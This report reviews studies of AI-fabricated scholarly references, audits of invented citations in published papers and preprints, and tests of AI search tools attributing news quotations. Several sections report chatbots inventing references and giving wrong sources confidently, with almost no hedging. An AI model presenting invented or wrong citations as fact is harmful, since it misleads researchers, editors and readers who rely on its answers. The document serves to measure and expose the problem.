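In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, ChatGPT-5.3 gave 45 references that it presented as indexed in PubMed. Eleven were fully accurate, 19 were real but contained errors, and 15 could not be matched to any PubMed record, though some of those may exist outside PubMed. Counting each source once leaves 36 references, of which only four were fully accurate, so repeats of a few correct references made up much of the original 11.

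A chatbot can also avoid fabrication by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* evaluated answers to questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers classed 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 citations (15 per cent) as fabricated, but 21 of the 33 were general mentions of guidelines that nobody could look up. Of the 12 specific references, 5 (42 per cent) were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated nothing, but 34 of its 40 citations were such general mentions. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, gave 47 specific references, and all were verified.

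Bad references also tend to appear together in the same answers. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* covers five models' answers to orthodontic questions. Of the 457 answers that cited anything, 69 contained no citation that the researchers could verify. Those 69 answers included 143 DOIs, none of which was registered.

### What search changes

Several of these medical studies leave it unclear whether the chatbot searched the web. Studies that deliberately tested search tools found better but inconsistent results. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared tools on four cardiology topics and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17 per cent. Nine of these were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers wanted 22 articles, and all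 ten came after the eleventh reference. The model may have run out of suitable papers and kept adding references. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* gives less reason to trust a short list, because every tool except OpenEvidence returned fabricated references, usually starting with its first reply.

Xu and colleagues found no benefit from search. When they turned on both online search and step-by-step reasoning, the average rate of invalid references rose from 52.7 to 54.8 per cent, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5 to 59.0 per cent. This is weak evidence about search because the researchers accessed the models through another company's service, whose settings may not have given the models the search tools available in the developers' own products.

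*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tests more directly how models cite when they are given the records. Eleven models each chose about ten references from a set of bibliographic records. On average, at most 1.1 per cent of any model's citations matched no record in the set, and for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was zero. The models can evidently copy references reliably when they are given them. In Xu and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-5 produced invalid references about half the time.

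Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether three models with search turned on could find a paper's record and copy it correctly. The prompt supplied the title and first author, so the models had little opportunity to fabricate a whole reference, and the study mainly measures how often they corrupted real ones. The share of references that were completely right was 53.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 53.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.1 per cent for GPT-5.

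Most of the 1,372 references with at least one error (895) had only one or two fields wrong or missing, and only 14 clearly described a different paper. But the scoring was lenient about authors, because it checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had usually supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7 to 79.6 per cent. Some of that drop comes from shortened lists and different ways of writing the same name, but checking only the first author would miss the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found so often.

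### Taking the details from a database

Software could fetch reference details so that models don't have to write them out. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) argues that a model connected to a database may still corrupt the record as it processes the results. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers. With web search alone, the model produced a perfect reference for 28.2 per cent of them. When the software exported the chosen record from DBLP, a computer-science database, without the model rewriting it, the figure was 82.7 per cent.

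Rao and Callison-Burch built a similar tool, clibib. It sends a DOI, web address or title to the lookup service behind the reference manager Zotero and returns the record the publisher deposited. They tried it in two ways.

In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched. The share of completely correct references rose from 46.1 to 69.2 per cent for GPT-5 and from 53.0 to 70.4 per cent for Claude. But the models also introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of the fields they had previously got right.

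The second version separated the steps. Each model first wrote its reference using web search. Software then fetched the database record and checked that its title was similar enough. It gave the model both the record and the original reference, and told it to prefer the database's details if the titles matched. The model could not search during this revision. Across all three models, the share of completely correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of correct fields got worse.

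Rao and Callison-Burch credit the improvement over the first version to separating search from revision. Part of the improvement may also be explained by where the lookup started. In the first version, the model had to find the paper's DOI or web address itself, while in the second, according to the published algorithm, the lookup started from the DOI or address in the researchers' own data on the paper. A user who has only a title and an author doesn't have that information, so 78.3 per cent is probably optimistic for ordinary use.

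The improvement could also be partly circular, because the researchers used the same Zotero service to build their answer key. To check, they looked at only the three subjects for which they had compared records with an independent database, and found a slightly larger gain than in the full set. Circularity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The tool rarely fixes a reference that describes the wrong paper. The second version fully corrected 57.9 per cent of references with one or two errors, but only 2 of the 14 that described a different paper. It also cannot supply a record that the databases lack. In the first version, 11.1 per cent of lookups found nothing, and the share was higher for recent papers and for papers on AI.

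### Models released since mid-2026

No published test has measured how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon fabricates scholarly references. The newest model given the usual kind of reference test is ChatGPT-5.6 Luna. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to Luna in August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. Using the same questions makes the two versions easier to compare, but the researchers could not tell whether either had retrieved documents automatically, so any improvement could have come from a better model or from added search.

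The closest evidence on the newest models concerns Thai law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on legal questions and checked whether the sections of law they cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2 per cent.

These rates are far below those in the tests of scholarly references, but the task is easier. A country has a limited number of laws, and each numbers its sections in order. A model that remembers the name of a long code can add almost any plausible number and cite a section that exists, even if it is the wrong one. A guessed reference to a journal article is much less likely to match a real one, so the same rates can't be assumed for papers in an obscure medical field. The result does show that these models seldom invent the name of a law, which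 was the more common failure among the 33 models.

### Has the rate fallen?

The table lists the main results, roughly from the oldest models to the newest. The last column gives errors in real references where they can be determined from the study.

| Models | Search | Study | Fabricated or unmatched | Errors in real references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Off | Walters and Wilder | 55% | 43% |
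| GPT-4 | Off | Walters and Wilder | 18% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | Linardon and colleagues | 19.9% | 45.4% |
| 13 models, late 2024 to 2025 | Off | Xu and colleagues | 52.7% on average | Not measured |
| The same 13 | On, through another service | Xu and colleagues | 54.8% on average | Not measured |
| Ten models, including GPT-5-mini | Off | Naser | 11.4% to 56.8% | Not measured |
| ChatGPT-5 | Unclear | *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | 7.1% | Over half of all references faulty |
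| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | On | Rao and Callison-Burch | 1.8% of fields | 49.1% of all references faulty |
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Unclear | *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | 28.3% | 37% |
| 26 models, 2023 to May 2026 | Off | Topaz and colleagues | 55.4% | 65% |
| The five of those released in 2026 | Off | Topaz and colleagues | 35.3% | Only 31.8% of responses fully correct |

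The table does not reveal a trend, and the prompts, subjects and definitions of fabrication differ from row to row. Depending on the rows chosen, the rate can appear to fall steeply, from 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 7.1 per cent for ChatGPT-5, or to rise, from 18 per cent for GPT-4 to 19.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 28.3 per cent for the group that includes GPT-5.3.

Models that appear in more than one study show how large those differences are. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a rate of 14.2 per cent in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9 per cent in Naser's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a higher rate in Xu and colleagues' test, at 45.8 per cent, than in Naser's, at 33.5 per cent. Because neither test gives consistently higher rates, no single adjustment would make their figures comparable.

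Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because every model gets the same prompts. OpenAI's newer models invented fewer references in both studies that allow a direct comparison. The rate fell from 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 18 per cent for GPT-4 in one, and from 45.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini in Naser's test. Anthropic's small models got worse in Naser's test, from 48.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

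Topaz and colleagues provide the best evidence of a wider decline. The five models from 2026 fabricated references 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for all 26 models together. Model size complicates even this comparison, because the full set includes several very small models, and at every developer that supplied more than one size, the smallest gave the fewest real references with working identifiers. Newer models may also do better partly because their training data covers more recent papers.

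The leading models are therefore probably inventing fewer references over time when they work without search, but the annual rate of decline can't be estimated reliably, and not every new release improves. Less fabrication also doesn't guarantee accurate references. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in Topaz and colleagues' test, gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of its responses but got every detail right in only 48.1 per cent.

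## How many invented references have reached published papers?

Well under 1 per cent of the references in most collections of published papers are fabricated, but the number has risen steeply since 2023. The largest audit estimates that about 147,000 fabricated references entered four collections in 2025. Auditors who tried to identify individual cases have found a few thousand. Both counts give rates far below those in the chatbot experiments, partly because authors don't use a chatbot for every reference.

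### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Three of their four sources are preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, from which they took a random tenth of the papers published since 2020.

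Software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index the researchers had built from the bibliographic databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1 per cent of the references. Many of the rest cited non-academic sources or had titles that the software had extracted badly. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic ones, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent. They then extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which cut it to 1.54 per cent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clearly matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

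A reference that remains unmatched after all this may still be real, so Zhao and colleagues don't label any single one as invented. They use the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as a baseline for ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. That rate stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute the excess over the baseline to references invented by AI. If 1 per cent of references had gone unmatched in 2021 and 1.4 per cent in 2025, for example, they would estimate that AI invented 0.4 per cent of references in 2025. This spares them from judging millions of doubtful cases, but if anything else made references harder to match after 2022, the estimate would wrongly include those references too.

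| Collection | Papers | References | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last column totals 12,738. Nearly two-thirds come from PubMed Central, where the researchers have evidently scaled up from their sample to the whole archive. SSRN's rate is the least reliable of the four, because an excess of 767 at 1.91 per cent implies only about 40,000 references for that month. That is far fewer than the collection's monthly average, so an unusual batch of manuscripts could have changed the rate a lot.

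Zhao and colleagues reached the 2025 total of 146,932 by assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. They consider it conservative because their search tolerates misspellings and checks only titles, so a reference with a real title but invented authors should not be counted. The total is still extrapolated from a statistical excess, so its last few digits mean very little.

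The excess is spread over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 per cent of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central shows the same pattern, with rises of 1.4 and 0.02 points. On SSRN, where more papers were badly affected, the rises were 7.4 and 2.0 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few offenders cannot be responsible. That is convincing for the number of papers affected but less so for the number of references, since one paper with 20 invented references adds as many as 20 papers with one each.

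### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Because the method doesn't identify individual inventions, studying the people involved takes an extra step. Zhao and colleagues give each unmatched reference a probability p of being invented, which depends on the month, and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary matching failure. With the made-up rates above, p would be about 0.29 (0.4 ÷ 1.4). For a matched reference, both are zero. They then fit

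outcome = constant + field effect + month effect + βp + θq + error

The outcome might be the number of papers that the citing paper's last author had published by 2022. The coefficient β measures the difference between authors who cite invented references and the comparison group, and θ measures the same difference for authors whose references merely failed to match.

By this estimate, papers with invented references had last authors who had published far less by 2022 than last authors on other papers from the same field and time. The gap was 62.1 per cent on arXiv, 62.6 per cent on bioRxiv, 73.2 per cent on SSRN and 27.4 per cent in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams.

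By 2025 the less experienced authors had largely caught up in output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI has made it easier for inexperienced or careless researchers to produce many papers. Some catching up would have happened anyway, because many people who had published little by 2022 were at the start of their careers. Zhao and colleagues matched the main comparison group on field and date, not career stage.

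On arXiv, authors named in invented references are 22.2 per cent less likely than usual to match any known researcher. Those who do match tend to be prominent, with 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. They are also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, although Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender only suggestive. One would expect prominent names from a model that recombines pieces of its training text, where well-known researchers appear most often.

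The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors. A chatbot may have suggested some of these references too, in which case AI-assisted literature searches could be shifting much more credit to prominent authors than the invented references alone do.

### What moderators and editors let through

Volunteers and software screen submissions to arXiv, though they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2 per cent, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators removed some invented references by rejecting papers that were probably poor in other ways. But they reject so few papers that an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references still appeared in accepted ones.

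To see whether journals catch these references before publication, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. The sample contains only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it can be used to measure how often authors and editors correct a reference list, but not how many manuscripts journals reject. The figure may also be somewhat high if it includes real references that failed to match, since nobody had a reason to remove those.

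Other evidence suggests that journals filter out many affected manuscripts. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, said she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of false references. Neither figure is a general estimate, since Grounded AI sells its software to publishers and Johnston edits a single journal. But both are compatible with the bioRxiv result, because editors may reject many affected manuscripts and still rarely correct the references in those they accept.

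A journal's influence is a limited guide to its rate of invented references. Within PubMed Central, the rate was markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth. Across the tenths in between, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no consistent pattern.

### Identifying individual cases

The figure of one PubMed-indexed paper in 277 comes from an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' study, the audit counts specific references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team started with 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contain 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million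 had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software retrieved the record that each identifier led to and compared it with the details in the reference. When the two didn't match, filters removed harmless discrepancies, such as abbreviated titles. The researchers then looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an ordinary reference error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to a different work.

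They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91 per cent) had one or two and 246 had three or more. The worst example they describe is a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024.

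Review articles were affected more often than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. Reviews usually cite more works, so their authors aren't necessarily more careless. The higher rate still matters because doctors and writers of clinical guidelines often rely on reviews instead of the original studies.

The software's precision was 91 per cent. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 references it classed as fabricated would be false alarms. Nobody measured recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software found, and it may be low. A fabricated reference has no PubMed record, so the audit could detect one only if it carried another article's identifier. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report suggests that matching software used by publishers or the archive added these identifiers, and that the most obvious fabrications are among the references without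 any. The audit left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, or 23 per cent of the total.

Ella Flemyng is head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. She told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its method on 500 records but left out many details of how it worked.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers as of February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Many of the papers had come out only months earlier, and their publishers may not have known of the problem, so the figure is better evidence of a failure to check references than of a refusal to act.

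The same team later audited 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which reproduces Columbia's press release, describes the audit, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). The researchers checked the 21.6 million references with a DOI and classed 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 of those 1,135 references and confirmed 85.8 per cent as fabricated. The share of papers affected rose from about one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. From these rates, the team estimates that about 8,500 of the roughly 7 million papers published in these fields since January 2023 contain a fabricated reference.

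Most of the affected papers in this audit had one or two fabricated references, but 27 had five or more, and those 27 contained over a third of all the fabricated references found.

In the *PNAS* audit, physics had the highest rate, at 25.6 affected papers per 10,000, compared with 11.1 in computer science and AI. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. The results may differ because the *PNAS* team checked only references with DOIs, and computer scientists often cite conference papers and preprints without giving a DOI.

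### *Nature*'s estimate of 110,000 publications

The *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill includes a survey that its reporters carried out with Grounded AI. The company drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers for each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its software, Veracity, compared their references with scholarly databases and the web, and gave each publication a risk score that reflected how many serious faults the references had and how typical those faults were of AI. To learn which faults are typical, the company had used two AI models to generate 20,000 papers.

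Reporters then manually checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. In 65, at least one reference was to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The reporters could not settle the other 13, some of which cited non-English regional journals or had errors a person might easily have made.

Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6 per cent. Applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives about 114,000, which the feature reports as "more than 110,000". The figure is for publications, not individual references.

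Naddaf and Quill call the figure of 110,000 publications a rough estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 140,000. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the literature resembles the work published by five large publishers. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references. The reporters also checked only 100 publications, although the software had found some risk in a few hundred more. Both the weaker checks at smaller publishers and the unchecked publications suggest that 110,000 is too low, but no one has measured by how much.

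### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers have a few weeks to review thousands of submissions. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology, and at their workshops.

Checking all 741,656 references by hand would have been impractical, so they concentrated on those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, for which good databases exist. If no title in the databases was at least 90 per cent similar to the one cited, they marked the reference to check by hand. This left 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers. They stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one bad reference, so they counted the papers with bad references, not the references themselves.

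They confirmed 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28 per cent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 per cent). EMNLP, the last conference in the series, had 154 of these, including 105 in its two main categories of paper rather than in workshops or side events.

Only one in ten of the papers that the software flagged had a bad reference. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a problem in 5 per cent of papers with one flagged reference and 77 per cent of those with four or more. Most of the false alarms came from extraction errors and small differences in wording.

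GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found the 100 faulty references that Ansari later classified. They were in 53 papers, about 1 per cent of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Even a casual reader should have noticed two of the references, including one whose author is "Firstname Lastname". As in the *PNAS* audit, most of the affected papers had only one or two bad references, but the four worst papers together had at least a quarter of the total, including 13 in one paper.

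*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) covers four other computer-science conferences from 2025. It reports 38 references whose titles could not be found at the place cited or through Google, and another 46 in which most of the listed authors were wrong.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on the teaching of computing. The papers were published since 2021, a period that includes several years before chatbots were in common use. Software compared the references with the records of the field's main publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The researchers then searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, contained invented details. All 14 papers date from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number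 of such references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 per cent of papers were affected.

One author can change numbers this small a lot. A single paper at another conference contained seven of the 30. Denny and colleagues also looked for unmatched titles only in references to the field's own conferences and journals, so they would have missed a reference to an invented article in a psychology journal.

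The conference studies count some corrupted references as well as fabricated ones. Of the 30 references Denny and colleagues counted, 17 have the title of a real paper but at least some invented authors. Sakai and colleagues count a reference to a real paper if two or more key details are wrong, and Ansari classed 27 of the NeurIPS references as partly real. Their rates would be lower if they had counted only references with invented titles.

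### How much of the increase is due to AI?

In a few cases, authors have said that AI was responsible. A co-author of the dentistry paper that miscited Guillaume Cabanac traced the error to ChatGPT. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) reports that researchers at a Korean government institute withdrew a paper after finding that AI had made up 11 of its references. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, apologised for AI-generated references in a NeurIPS paper he co-authored. These admissions show that AI has caused some fabricated references, but not how much of the increase it explains. The *Lancet* team could not determine the cause of the fabrications it counted, and Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) makes the same point about the *PNAS* audit.

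Human error is the oldest alternative explanation. CIDRAP notes that earlier systematic reviews found mistakes unrelated to chatbots in about a quarter of the references in medical journals. But people typically misspell a name or copy the wrong year, and they have no obvious reason to invent whole titles more often in 2024 than in 2019. Denny and colleagues could check for a change over time because they applied the same procedure to every year from 2021, and they confirmed no invented references before 2025. Most of the references that looked suspicious to them turned out to be harmless. Of 828 whose authors didn't seem to match the ACM's records, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the ACM's data, and another 188 were acceptable variants.

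Gaps in the databases could also produce an apparent increase. Databases are less likely to list a paper from last month than one from 2019, so references in the newest papers could be harder to match even if every one is real. This could be a problem for Zhao and colleagues' method, which counts any unmatched references above the old baseline as invented. But missing recent papers would not easily explain why the rise began in 2023, or why papers whose abstracts look more AI-written have more unmatched references.

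The *Lancet* team notes that changes in which journals PubMed Central includes could have affected its figures. If the archive had taken in more careless journals in 2024, the rate of invented references would have risen even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Changes in the archive cannot explain similar increases on three preprint servers, or the jump from one year to the next at the same conferences.

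Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on their author lists, probably account for some of the cases. The *Lancet* team found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers had 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications are concentrated among large open-access publishers, where others have also found more paper-mill activity. Paper mills can use chatbots too, so the same fabricated reference can involve both. Topaz also thinks that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references come from honest authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

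Invented references are moderately correlated with AI use across subfields. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much of the text in arXiv abstracts came from language models, based on the frequency of words these models use unusually often, and compared this with the rate of invented references in each subfield. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The measure is indirect, because an author may have a chatbot polish an abstract and still compile the references by hand. Subfields that took up AI quickly may also share other traits, such as rapid growth and many newcomers, that partly explain the correlation.

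OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but both large audits find that invented references increased most sharply from mid-2024. The *Lancet* team points to publication delays of 100 to 200 days. But a paper submitted in early 2023 would have come out by that autumn, so those delays leave most of a year unexplained. Zhao and colleagues also find the late rise in preprints, which don't wait for peer review.

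They suggest it reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. None of the audits tests this, and a tool that copies from real records should fabricate less than a chatbot working from memory. Researchers may instead have started asking chatbots for references later than they started using them for prose.

The kinds of errors in the references are better evidence. In the controlled test of 26 models, the models got the author list wrong more often than any other detail, and all 17 partly real references that Denny and colleagues found had at least some invented authors. Nick Morley of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the faults his company saw in 2025 differ from those it saw before language models became common. The *Nature* survey is not independent confirmation, though, because its software selected publications for manual checking partly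 by how much their errors resembled those AI makes.

AI is therefore very likely the main cause of the increase. No other explanation accounts for a rise across so many fields and types of publication at about the same time. But a particular invented reference doesn't prove that an author used a chatbot, because the author could have copied it from a database.

### How invented references enter databases

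Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an article that doesn't exist can get its own entry if a published paper cites it. A researcher who searches for the topic may then import the details into a reference manager, and the entry will look much like any other.

Sakai and colleagues traced one invented paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", which Google Scholar listed as a 2024 ACL paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers found nothing with a similar title elsewhere, but at least two other papers cite it. In another case, an entry for a real report on safety in reinforcement learning gave the wrong arXiv number, and the error spread to hundreds of later citations. A nonexistent reference shows that the citing author never opened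 the work, but Sakai and colleagues argue from these cases that it does not prove the author used AI, and they oppose automatic penalties.

Zhao and colleagues looked for references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. The share of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

This can mislead auditors as well as authors. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if several papers have cited it, so they miss invented references that have spread that far. The *Lancet* team also used Google Scholar in its final search. If the team accepted entries based only on citations, it would have missed the same references, and the undercount would grow as more invented references entered the databases. A reader who finds a title in Google Scholar should therefore look for the work itself, or at least for a page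 from its publisher.

Even a reference with a working DOI may be invented. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* describes a preliminary study by researchers at the University of Warsaw and Samsung. Language models asked to make up an expert tend to produce the same names, often in the same combinations. Claude, for example, tends to pair Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records that credit academic work to such invented people, in journals that don't exist and with false publication dates. The records had real DOIs, registered through the organisation DataCite, so other academic systems can find and process them. A reference to one of these records would match its title, authors and DOI, and so would pass most automated checks.

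Language models may also reproduce invented references from their training data. One of the NeurIPS references names a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari found the identical reference in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He infers that a language model learned it from the preprint and repeated it. But the NeurIPS authors could have copied it from the preprint, or an AI search tool could have retrieved it, and the published reference alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

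## Can AI search tools identify and link the right news article?

When researchers gave AI search tools a passage from a news article and asked where it came from, most of the tools got at least part of the answer wrong more than half the time. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran this test on ChatGPT in late 2024 and on eight tools in early 2025. In the larger test, error rates ranged from 37 to 94 per cent, and the answers rarely expressed uncertainty. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models, so these figures can't be taken as error rates for current tools.

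### The first test, on ChatGPT

Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes the first test, which the Tow Center ran soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT search. The researchers randomly selected 20 publishers. Some had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and the rest had no formal relationship with it. The researchers chose one quotation from each of ten articles per publisher, 200 in all, and made sure that Google or Bing returned the source article in the top three results for each quotation. They then asked ChatGPT to identify each source and checked the publisher, date and web address it gave.

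ChatGPT's answer was partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the 200 quotations (76.5 per cent). Only seven answers included a hedging word such as "might" or a statement that ChatGPT couldn't find the article, so at least 146 wrong answers came without warning. Forty of the quotations were from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, the program that fetches web pages for the tool. Blocking can't explain most of the errors, because even if ChatGPT got all 40 of those wrong, it also got 113 of the other 160 wrong (71 per cent).

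More than a third of the answers credited the wrong source. In one, ChatGPT attributed a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to a *Time* article about LGBTQ+ rights published ten days earlier. ChatGPT's wrong answers looked much like its right ones, whereas someone who pastes an exact quotation into Google or Bing typically sees either the matching words in bold or a message that there are no results.

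When the researchers repeated a query, ChatGPT usually gave a different answer. For one quotation from the *Washington Post*, it first named the *New York Times* as the source, with the wrong date and no link. On the second attempt it gave the right article, publisher and date, with a working link. The researchers suggest that the cause was the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. ChatGPT may also have retrieved different pages on the two attempts.

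### Eight tools and 1,600 queries

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar extended the test to other companies in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025. They tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. They chose 20 publishers with differing policies on AI, randomly selected ten articles from each, and picked an excerpt from every article by hand. As before, they used only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. They ran 1,600 queries, giving each excerpt to each tool once and asking for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

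They graded the answers by hand on whether the article, the publisher and the web address were right, and used six labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three details right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some details right, others missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some details right, others wrong |
| Completely incorrect | All three details wrong or missing |
| Not provided | No information given |
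| Crawler blocked | The publisher bars the tool's crawler |

The sixth label records a publisher's settings and has no bearing on whether an answer was right.

Together the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the queries. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains that this figure includes both partially and completely incorrect answers. An answer that named the right article and publisher but gave a dead link would therefore count as wrong.

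| Tool | Wrong answers, share of queries |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% |
| Copilot | 40% |
| Perplexity Pro | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 68% |
| Gemini | 76% |
| Grok 2 | 77% |
| Grok 3 | 94% |

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar give the figures for Perplexity, ChatGPT and Grok 3 in their text. The other five come from AI Unpacker, a much less authoritative website, so they are best treated as approximate. They are at least consistent with the study, since the eight rates average 63 per cent.

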